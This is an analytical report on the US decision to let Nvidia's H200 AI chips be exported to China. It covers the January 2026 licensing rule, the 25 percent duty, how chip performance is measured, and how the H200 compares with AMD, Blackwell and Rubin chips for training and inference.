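# How much computing power Nvidia H200 exports could give China's AI developers

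## What the United States approved, and why computing power matters

The American company Nvidia designs the H200, a processor for artificial intelligence (AI), and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures it. Until January 2026, American export controls barred its sale to China. On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued a rule allowing it to review applications to sell the H200 and comparable chips to Chinese customers case by case. President Donald Trump had announced the change on 8 December 2025, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

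The US Commerce Department had approved shipments of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China by the end of May, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), but Beijing held back most imports. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November, as its interim chief executive confirmed in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

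### Training, inference and the chips behind them

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model makes predictions about a piece of text, and a program measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. This repeats across an enormous body of data. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens the behavior that scored well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

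Engineers measure this computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight in use for each token of data (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, would take more than 300 years on one chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days. Real chips fall well short of full speed, so real runs take longer or use more chips.

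A single chatbot answer takes almost no computing power by comparison. But a popular service answers many people at once, and reinforcement learning also requires a lot of inference, because the model has to generate all those attempts before they can be scored. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between training the next model and serving the current one.

An AI chip, or accelerator, does multiplications and additions in huge parallel batches, and vendors advertise its arithmetic speed more than any other figure. But the processor can only work on data that has reached it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor in the same package, holds the model's weights and working data. The memory's capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip. Its bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from it each second, often determines how fast the model generates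 text, because the chip must read the weights again for each new token.

Large models do not fit on one chip. A trillion weights at 8 bits each fill a thousand gigabytes, several times what an H200 holds, so a group of chips has to share the model and exchange intermediate results. In training, thousands of chips also have to combine their corrections to the weights at every step. If the links between chips are slow, processors sit idle waiting for data, and the group delivers less computing power than the chips' individual speeds would suggest.

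Computing power is only one ingredient of AI progress, alongside researchers, data and electricity, but much of it comes from chips that must pass through customs, which makes it an obvious target for export controls. Since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has unevenly expanded its controls to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls seem to target a real constraint. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, write in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that Chinese AI companies themselves name the chip shortage as the critical bottleneck.

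### Where the H200 stands among AI chips

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which was followed by Blackwell and then Rubin. It has the same processor design as the H100, also a Hopper chip, but better memory. According to CNAS, the H200 became commercially available in the second quarter of 2024 and the American shift to more advanced chips came in early 2025, so it was among the most advanced chips only briefly. By November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, was pointing to a backlog of demand for newer products such as Vera Rubin, the system that carries the Rubin chip, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

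The H20 is a third Hopper chip, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with reduced performance to satisfy earlier controls. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. They describe the H20 as previously the most powerful chip Chinese firms could legally buy. By that measure, the January change was a big step up, even though the H200 was aging.

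The approval's effect depends mostly on Nvidia, because the MI325X, a chip of the same class as the H200 made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, sold in far smaller numbers. CNAS estimates that all MI325X sales equal the computing power of 97,000 H200s, compared with about two million H200s sold.

Huawei's Ascend series is China's leading line of AI chips. Tang and Tran say the H200 has better software, better networking across large clusters and more performance per watt, but that the gap narrows where Chinese engineers have tuned a whole system around domestic chips. Asking prices also suggest that the H200 has an advantage. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person familiar with the matter in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as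 China withholds import approval* (2026). Blackwell servers went for more than 20 million yuan. This is one person's account of an unofficial market, so the exact prices are uncertain, but old hardware does not normally triple in price when buyers have a good substitute.

### The January rule

BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Some lawyers describe that standard as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under case-by-case review, BIS still decides every application. In *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026) advised their clients that the bureau would probably approve at least some applications, and that the outcome would depend on the exporter,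 the customer and the bureau's view of national security.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the US government's measure of arithmetic speed, weighted by the number of bits in each number. Total DRAM bandwidth is the speed of the chip's connection to its memory, including HBM. Exporters must also report the capacity of the memory inside the package and the speed of the links to other chips, but the rule doesn't limit either.

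The easier review covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment directly from Taiwan to China is still subject to the presumption of denial, so every eligible chip must first pass through the United States. There, an independent US-headquartered laboratory must confirm before export that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

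Several of the other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips that American users want. Exports of each chip are also capped at half of its American sales. Nvidia therefore could not use this route for a new chip made only for China, as the H20 was, because such a chip would have no American sales.

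In a statement that Mortlock and colleagues quote, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that BIS would not approve a single H200 license if it applied the supply condition in good faith, because American demand far exceeded supply. Reported shortages supported her argument. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive had called advanced manufacturing capacity "about three times short" of demand, and that SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, had sold out through 2026. BIS still approved hundreds of thousands of chips, so whatever supporting data the applicants submitted, the condition did not act as a ban.

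The remaining certifications concern who uses the chips. The buyer cannot be a military or military-intelligence user or use the chips for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and cannot give such users remote access. The exporter must describe the buyer's customer screening and physical security and list any remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A cloud provider that receives the chips needs the bureau's permission to share model weights trained on them with undisclosed users.

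Egan and Sanders consider these safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, because a chip can change hands once it is inside China and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services. This is a serious objection if the worry is military use, but it matters much less for an estimate of China's total computing power, since an H200 adds the same amount to that total whoever in China uses it.

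The presumption of denial remained for chips above either limit, including Nvidia's main Blackwell and Rubin data-center chips, and for sales to the foreign operations of companies headquartered in China.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the change in a BIS press release by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." In one version of that argument, Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips will stay dependent on them. Tang and Tran saw little sign of that dependence by February, when Beijing was still pressing ahead with domestic replacements.

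### The 25 percent payment

The January rule contains no revenue payment, though news reports often describe the deal as a license in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The payment comes from a separate document, Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). In it, the president used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him adjust imports that threaten national security, to put a 25 percent duty on a very narrow class of chips from 15 January.

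By CNAS's reading, only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both the duty and the export rule. Chips for American data centers, research, startups and some other domestic uses are exempt. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules that out. An H200 bound for China therefore incurs a nonrefundable duty when it enters the United States for its laboratory test.

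The arrangement may not be legal. The export-control statute forbids any fee "in connection with" a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service sets out arguments on both sides and finds no court ruling on the fee ban. It also notes that the companies paying the duty have little reason to challenge it, since they could lose their licenses if they won. The duty affects how much computing power is exported only through the price, and a 25 percent charge seems unlikely to have deterred many buyers in a market where the asking price had tripled.

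### Permitted, delivered and added computing power

People often conflate three quantities when they argue about the H200. Permitted computing power is the amount US licenses allow Chinese customers to buy. Delivered computing power is the amount that reaches Chinese data centers and can run. Added computing power is how much more Chinese developers have with these chips than they would have had without them.

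The best-known early estimate came from CNAS, which calculated in January that China could buy more than twice the computing power its own factories would produce in 2026, enough to train models that match or exceed the best American ones. That was a reasonable estimate of what Washington permitted, but purchases on that scale would also require Beijing's cooperation. Covington warned the same month that Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that Washington licensed.

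Even after permitted chips leave the United States, they may not reach developers in China. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, two people told reporters, according to AsiaOne. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips counted as having arrived, but they were not being used to train AI models. Hong Kong cannot power them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

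Added computing power is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on how much computing power Chinese developers would have had without the exports, which nobody can observe. If a Chinese company installs a thousand H200s and stops renting a thousand similar chips in Malaysia, delivered computing power rises but the company can do no more than before. Tang and Tran expect some substitution of this kind. H200s could also displace domestic chips. If Huawei could make more Ascends but lacks customers, each imported H200 may displace one. If a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's output, as one of the production estimates behind CNAS's figures assumes, Huawei sells everything it can make with or without the imports, and each H200 adds nearly its full computing power.

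On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require a license for advanced chips going to data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, the equivalent of fewer than a thousand H200s. If that rule holds and Chinese companies lose rented capacity abroad, each H200 that reaches the mainland will make more difference than it would have in January.

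## How to measure a chip, applied to the H200 and MI325X

The January rule's limit of 21,000 and the November threshold of 12 million are both measured in total processing performance (TPP), and most estimates of what H200 exports are worth start from TPP too. TPP is easy to calculate, but it only covers arithmetic. A chip's memory and its links to other chips also matter, and for some work they matter more than arithmetic does.

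### Total processing performance

The arithmetic of AI consists mostly of one repeated step: multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The legal definition of TPP, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), starts from how many of these steps a chip can do per second at its theoretical peak:

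TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count multiplication and addition as separate operations. Their advertised speeds, in teraFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second), already include it, so TPP is the datasheet speed times the number of bits. This must be the dense speed, which is for ordinary calculations in which the chip skips nothing. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

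The H200 does 989.5 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a score of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, so the score is the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

The H20 does 148 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, for a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia evidently designed it to stay under the export-control limits. One of the thresholds for data-center chips is a TPP of 2,400, which is 32 points above the H20's. The controls also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 3.2 points per square millimeter of processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the area of the H100 and H200 processor as 814 square millimeters. If the H20 uses the same processor with parts switched off, it has 2.9 points per square millimeter, which is below that limit as well.

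AMD's MI325X comes just as close to the newer limit. AMD lists 1,307.4 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 20,918, less than half a percent below the January rule's 21,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the MI325X in that rule as an example of a qualifying chip, so it probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The H200's TPP is only about three-quarters of the limit.

### Memory and links

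The H200 holds 141 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to Nvidia. The MI325X holds 256 GB and reads it at 6 TB/s.

A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough for a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight with a little room for working data. A server with eight MI325Xs has 2,048 GB, and the same model leaves more than half of it free. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so the model needs a second server.

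The H200 and MI325X appear to have nearly equal bandwidth for links to other chips. Nvidia lists 900 GB/s for each H200, and AMD lists seven links of 128 GB/s for each MI325X, or 896 GB/s in total. Two specification pages from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA H200 SXM* and *AMD Instinct MI325X*, give 450 and 448 GB/s for the same links because they count traffic in only one direction, whereas the January rule counts both.

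Total link speed doesn't show how the chips in a server are wired together. The eight H200s in a server communicate through switches, so a chip can use its whole link speed to reach any one of the others. Each MI325X has a separate link to each of its seven neighbors, so two chips can exchange data at only 128 GB/s, even when their other links are idle. This hardly matters when all eight chips exchange equal amounts of data at once, but if engineers split a model across just two chips, the H200s have about seven times the link speed.

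These are the main specifications of the four chips, with all arithmetic speeds dense and link speeds counting both directions:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
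| MI325X | 1,307.4 | 2,614.9 | 20,918 | 256 | 6.0 | 896 |

Nvidia sells two versions of the H200. The figures here are for the standard version, the SXM. The other version, the H200 NVL, is for air-cooled servers and has the same memory but about 16 percent less arithmetic speed.

### When arithmetic sets the pace and when memory does

Suppose a single H200 runs a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 70 GB, for one user. To produce each token, the chip has to read all 70 GB from memory, which takes 14.6 milliseconds at 4.8 TB/s. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The processor therefore spends more than 99 percent of its time waiting for data, so doubling its arithmetic speed would make almost no difference to the user.

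When many people use the model at once, the chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for every user. The reading time stays at 14.6 milliseconds, while the time spent on arithmetic grows with each additional user. The two are equal at about 206 users, and beyond that arithmetic limits the speed.

The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the same weights, only slightly longer than the H200. But its arithmetic is much slower, at 0.47 milliseconds per user, and it reaches the crossover at just 37 users. How much better the H200 is therefore depends on the work:

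- With one user, the H200 is 1.2 times as fast as the H20.
- With 100 users, it is 3.2 times as fast.
- With 206 users or more, it is 6.7 times as fast.

This calculation somewhat overstates the importance of processing speed because it leaves out the working data that each user's conversation stores in memory. The chip has to read this data and cannot share it among users, so a real service can stay memory-limited with far more users than this.

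Engineers usually express the crossover as operations per byte. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates a crossover of about 214 for one version of the H100 by dividing its peak 16-bit speed, 835 teraFLOP/s, by its memory bandwidth, 3.9 TB/s. On that chip, memory bandwidth limits work that needs fewer than 214 operations per byte read, and arithmetic speed limits work that needs more. The same division gives 206 for the H200, 218 for the MI325X and 37 for the H20. The H20's figure is so low because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed but left it plenty of memory bandwidth.

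Pretraining is limited mostly by arithmetic speed, because the chips process thousands of tokens together and use each weight they read from memory in many calculations. The same is true of reading a long prompt. Generating an answer token by token is limited by memory bandwidth unless the service has many users. Reinforcement learning includes both kinds of work. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire similarly says that training needs high TPP and high memory bandwidth, while for inference bandwidth is often the more important of the two.

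Memory has become a tighter limit than computing speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. The H200's better memory partly made up for this lag.

### How comparisons go wrong

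Days after Trump announced the policy change, TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200's computing performance at 13 times the H20's (3,958 teraFLOP/s against 296). Both numbers are genuine, but they measure different things.

The H200's advertised speed of 3,958 assumes sparse data. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero, but only if at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. When data fits that pattern, the chip calculates twice as fast. An ordinary model's weights do not fit it unless the model's developers force them to. Nvidia's H200 datasheet (2023) marks 3,958 with the footnote "With sparsity." Lenovo Press, which documents Lenovo's servers, lists 1,979 without sparsity and 3,958 with it.

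The H20's 8-bit speed of 296 is usually quoted without being marked dense or sparse, but the export rules imply that it must be dense. A dense speed of 296 gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, where a company designing to the rules would aim. If 296 were the sparse speed, the dense speed would be 148 and the TPP 1,184, and Nvidia would have given up about half the performance it could legally sell.

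On dense performance, the H200 is 1,979 ÷ 296, or about 6.7, times as fast as the H20. Using the H200's sparse figure instead would double that ratio. McGuire's figure of "over six times" agrees with the dense comparison. Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips by a factor of 6.7, from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

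Mixing precisions produces the same kind of error. Chips that support 8-bit numbers typically process them twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so comparing one chip's 8-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed makes the first look twice as fast as it should. This mistake is easy to make with the H200, because 1,979 is both its dense 8-bit speed and its sparse 16-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law," a popular claim about how fast Nvidia's chips improve, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. The resulting estimate of progress is nearly double theirs.

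TPP avoids this problem by multiplying by the number of bits, but it also leaves out the real gains from using fewer bits. A developer who can run a model at 8 bits instead of 16 gets twice as much done, yet the chip's TPP is no higher. McGuire points out that TPP therefore misses an advantage of the H200, which supports 8-bit arithmetic, over chips that don't. It also misses the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

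Some published figures describe a whole server. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) lists 32 petaFLOP/s for a server of eight H200s (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s). That is about eight times 3,958 teraFLOP/s, the speed of one chip with sparsity, and 16 times the dense speed of one chip. An AMD brochure's 8-bit figures for the MI325X also differ by a factor of 16: 2.6 petaFLOP/s for the chip, 20.9 for the eight-chip platform and 41.8 for the platform with sparsity.

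AMD seems to have made this mistake in its own datasheet, where it claims that a single MI325X can hold a model with a trillion parameters (weights). The chip's 256 GB of memory would leave about two bits for each weight, far fewer than developers normally use. Eight of the chips would hold the model comfortably.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure, because no real workload reaches it and some chips fall further short of it than others. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, although it has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP.

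Software can account for a lot of the shortfall. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports tests of an Nvidia chip with two 16-bit number formats that the hardware handles equally fast. The results matched on one chip, but on eight chips working together one format was 38 percent faster, apparently because the software used a less efficient method for the other. Testing one company's chips with the faster format and a rival's with the slower one could easily have shown a hardware advantage that did not exist.

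### What H100-equivalents hide

To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts often convert each one into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1, an MI325X as 1.32 and an H20 as 0.15.

For pretraining, this is a reasonable shortcut. For inference it can mislead badly, because it leaves out the H200's larger memory and higher bandwidth, which exceed the H100's by 76 percent and 43 percent. The H200 was 1.9 times as fast as the H100 in Nvidia's own test with a 70-billion-weight model, though a vendor is likely to choose a favorable test. Bandwidth alone would explain a speedup of about 1.4 times. Much of the rest probably came from memory capacity, since Nvidia ran 32 requests at a time on the H200 and only 8 on the H100. At 8 bits per weight, that model would leave about 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200, so the H200 has room for many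 more conversations at once.

The H20 shows the problem even more clearly. A million H20s count as only 150,000 H100-equivalents, but each one reads its memory faster than an H100, so it can outperform an H100 when generating text for a few users at a time. China's existing H20s are therefore more useful for running models than their count in H100-equivalents implies, and replacing them with H200s would help training much more than it would help this kind of inference.

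### Why the MI325X has counted for less

On paper, the MI325X is the better chip. It has 32 percent more arithmetic speed than the H200, 25 percent more memory bandwidth and 82 percent more memory. These are fair comparisons, and they match the advantages AMD advertised, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AMD details Instinct MI325X GPU with 256GB of HBM3e*. The MI325X's main hardware drawbacks are its power use and the wiring between chips. It draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with the H200's 700, so it does slightly less arithmetic per watt.

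Buyers nevertheless seem to value the MI325X less than the H200. SemiAnalysis reports that it rents for less per hour, and describes its larger memory and lower price as "traded against the NVIDIA software ecosystem." Developers have spent years writing and tuning AI programs for Nvidia's chips, and moving those programs to AMD's chips may not be worth the effort.

A small loss of efficiency is enough to cancel the MI325X's advantage in peak speed. If an H200 achieved 40 percent of its peak speed in a training run and an MI325X achieved 30 percent, they would deliver almost the same computing power. These percentages are illustrative, but a difference of that size is plausible because fewer people have tuned the MI325X's software. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance lead without causing a major shift in the market.

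The MI325X also had little time to build up sales. Data Center Dynamics reported that it would become broadly available in early 2025, with its successor, the MI350, due in the second half of the same year. Low sales also reduce how many chips AMD can export to China, because the January rule caps each chip's exports at half of its own American sales, regardless of how many chips Nvidia sells. If total MI325X sales are equivalent to 97,000 H200s, as the Center for a New American Security estimated, AMD could export the equivalent of fewer than 50,000 H200s under the cap, even if every MI325X had gone to an American customer.

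There is little evidence of large Chinese orders either. The 879,000 approved chips that AsiaOne reported include both AMD's and Nvidia's, so AMD presumably received some licenses, but the combined total does not show how many or for which chips. DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AMD was focusing its work in China on AI personal computers, AI on local devices, developer communities and university partnerships. AMD therefore probably did not expect large orders for its data-center chips.

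## How the H200 compares with Blackwell and Rubin for training

An H200 does about 44 percent as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and 11 percent as much as one from the latest, Rubin. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the H200's disadvantage for training depends on how much the extra chips cost, how much electricity they need and how well they work together.

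### Blackwell and Rubin specifications

The main Blackwell data-center chips are the B200 and the later B300, also called Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia lists their speeds for eight-chip servers, and its 8-bit and 16-bit figures assume sparse data, so one chip's dense speed at those precisions is a sixteenth of the published figure. Nvidia's datasheets list 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth for both the eight-chip B200 server (Nvidia, 2026) and the eight-chip B300 server (Nvidia, 2025). For Rubin, Nvidia gives dense training speeds per chip.

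The numbers in parentheses are ratios to the H200. The H200 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic, so the 4-bit ratios are the newer chips' 4-bit speeds divided by the H200's 8-bit speed.

| | H200 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 989.5 | 2,250 (2.3) | 2,250 (2.3) | 4,000 (4.0) |
| 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 4,500 (2.3) | 4,500 (2.3) | 17,500 (8.8) |
| 4-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | none | 9,000 (4.5) | 13,500 (6.8) | 35,000 (17.7) |
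| Memory (GB) | 141 | 180 (1.3) | 262 (1.9) | 288 (2.0) |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 8 (1.7) | 8 (1.7) | 19.2 (4.0) |
| Links (TB/s) | 0.9 | 1.8 (2.0) | 1.8 (2.0) | 3 (3.3) |
| Power per chip (kW) | 1.28 | 1.79 (1.4) | 1.89 (1.5) | 2.5 (2.0) |

For the first three chips, the power figure is a server's maximum draw divided by eight. The H200 and B300 figures come from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank report on the export decision. Rubin's figure comes from Nvidia's estimate that a 100-megawatt data center can run 40,000 Rubin chips, so it presumably includes cooling and makes Rubin look slightly worse than it is.

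The B300 has more memory than the B200 but is no faster at 8 or 16 bits. Its extra arithmetic speed only helps developers who use 4-bit numbers. Rubin is nine times as fast as the H200 at 8 bits but only four times as fast at 16, because moving from 16 to 8 bits more than quadruples Rubin's speed and only doubles the H200's. Most models were still trained in 16-bit formats in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, and developers who keep using those formats would get only the fourfold gain.

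Rubin has reached customers, though probably not yet in the largest clusters. Nvidia says the chip's main system is in full production and that Taiwanese manufacturers are shipping it. Cloud companies around the world were offering it by mid-November 2026, according to Nvidia (2026). In benchmark results Nvidia published at the same time, its largest Rubin run used 1,024 chips and its largest Blackwell run used 10,240.

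### 72-chip racks and 4-bit numbers

Nvidia also sells its newer chips in racks of 72. The Blackwell versions are the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, and the Rubin version is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia's fast links connect all 72 chips in a rack, but they connect H200s only within a server of eight. To get data from a chip in another server, an H200 has to use the data-center network, which provides about 0.1 TB/s per chip instead of 0.9 TB/s.

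A bigger group lets engineers keep most of the traffic on the fast links. In a training run with 2,496 Blackwell chips, Nvidia spread each copy of a model with 405 billion weights over 64 chips in one rack and trained 39 copies in parallel. The chips holding a copy exchanged intermediate results inside the rack, and only the corrections to the weights had to travel between racks. A copy spread over 64 H200s would take up eight servers, so some intermediate results would have to cross the slower network.

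This is less of a handicap in training than in some kinds of inference. Industry experts told the Institute for Progress that pretraining needs less bandwidth on the fast links, and that engineers can divide the work to avoid most network bottlenecks.

The newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so rounding errors can spoil the training unless engineers manage them carefully. In November 2025, Nvidia submitted the first 4-bit results to MLPerf Training, the industry's main training benchmark. It ran the last few steps in 8 bits to recover accuracy. Nvidia reports that these runs were up to 1.4 times as fast as 8-bit runs on the same chips in the previous round, and better software accounted for some of that gain. The chips' peak speed is twice as high at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so the runs gained less than the peak speeds would suggest.

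Benchmark runs last minutes or hours, so they don't show that AI companies trust 4-bit arithmetic for training runs that last months. In December 2025, experts told the Institute for Progress that companies were not yet using it to speed up training of large models. Google and Anthropic relied on other chips that did not support 4-bit training. An 8-bit comparison therefore seems the best starting point, but it will understate Nvidia's progress if 4-bit training becomes common.

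### Measured training times

MLPerf Training measures how long a group of chips takes to train a model to a fixed level of accuracy. These results compare equal numbers of chips:

| Model | Chips | Older chip | Newer chip | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | 512 | H100: 269.1 minutes | GB200: 121.1 minutes | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 8 | H200: 21.8 minutes | GB200: 10.3 minutes | 2.1 |
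| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 1,024 | GB300: 8.03 minutes | Rubin: 4.14 minutes | 1.9 |

The first two comparisons come from Nvidia's June 2025 results, though the second uses Nvidia's reruns outside the official round. The H100's time is a good estimate of the H200's because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The measured speedups are also close to what we would expect from the specifications. The version of the B200 in the 72-chip rack has an 8-bit peak of 5,000 teraFLOP/s, about 2.5 times the H200's, and trained 2.1 to 2.2 times as fast.

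The gap grew with 4-bit training. According to Nvidia, by the end of 2025 the GB200 trained the 405-billion-weight model 3.2 times as fast as Hopper chips working in 8 bits, and the GB300 trained it 4.2 times as fast.

Rubin's measured lead over the GB300 is much smaller than its lead in peak speed. Across the seven tests in the November 2026 round, Nvidia found Rubin 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip, although its peak speed is at least 2.3 times as high at 4 bits and 3.5 times as high at 8 bits. The gain was largest for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and only 1.4-fold for reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5, also Chinese.

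Rubin will probably get faster as engineers tune its software. Nvidia raised the Blackwell-generation GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s in three months without changing the hardware. Even then, the chip reached only a third of its peak 8-bit speed.

The GB300 trains 4.2 times as fast as Hopper, and Rubin trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300, which suggests that one Rubin chip trains about as fast as six to eight H200s. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different models and Nvidia has a strong incentive to put the most work into its newest chips.

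### Testing the 50 percent estimate

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50 percent extra cost. It compared servers of eight H200s with servers of eight B300s, both working in 8 bits, and used cloud rents as a stand-in for purchase prices:

| | H200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 16 | 36 |
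| Median rent per hour | $22.58 | $41.24 |
| Maximum power (kW) | 10.2 | 15.1 |

The institute assumed that servers make up 71 percent of the American cluster's cost, the network between them 19 percent and energy 10 percent. Matching one B300 server takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers, which changes each part of the cost by a different amount:

- Servers cost 2.25 × 22.58 ÷ 41.24 = 1.23 times as much.
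- The network costs 2.25 times as much, because the institute assumes the same network cost per chip.
- Energy costs 2.25 × 10.2 ÷ 15.1 = 1.52 times as much.

The total is 0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45, or 45 percent extra cost. The institute also counts the extra layers of switches a larger network needs, which brings the result closer to its rounded figure of 50 percent. The network accounts for more than half of the extra cost, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that connecting an H200 costs as much as connecting a B300.

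The same formula shows how much other assumptions would change the result:

| Change to the institute's inputs | Cost of the H200 cluster (American cluster = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.45 |
| American cluster uses B200s | 1.6 |
| H200 servers cost 25 percent more because of the US duty | 1.7 |
| Launch prices replace rents | 1.7 |
| H200 servers cost three times as much | 3.2 |
| American cluster trains in 4 bits, at the measured speedup | 2.7 |
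| American cluster trains in 4 bits, at peak speed | 4.4 |
| American cluster uses Rubins that cost twice as much as B300s | 3.3 |

Comparing the H200 with the B300 rather than the B200 favors the H200. An American developer training in 8 bits gets no more arithmetic speed from a B300 than from a B200, which the institute lists at a lower rent of $35.40 per server. The H200 also looks worse when the comparison uses launch prices instead of rents. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 offers 3.54 times the H200's TPP and 2.57 times as much TPP per dollar, which implies that it cost only about 1.4 times as much at launch, while the institute's rent for the B300 is 1.8 times that for the H200. Launch prices are hard to establish, though, because Nvidia seldom publishes them and large customers negotiate their own.

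Prices in late 2026 affect the comparison more than any of these adjustments. At the tripled asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China, the Chinese cluster would cost more than three times as much as the American one, if American B300 prices had stayed the same. But those asking prices reflect Beijing's import restrictions. A company that could import freely would pay closer to Nvidia's price plus the 25 percent duty, and its cluster would cost about 1.7 times as much as the American one.

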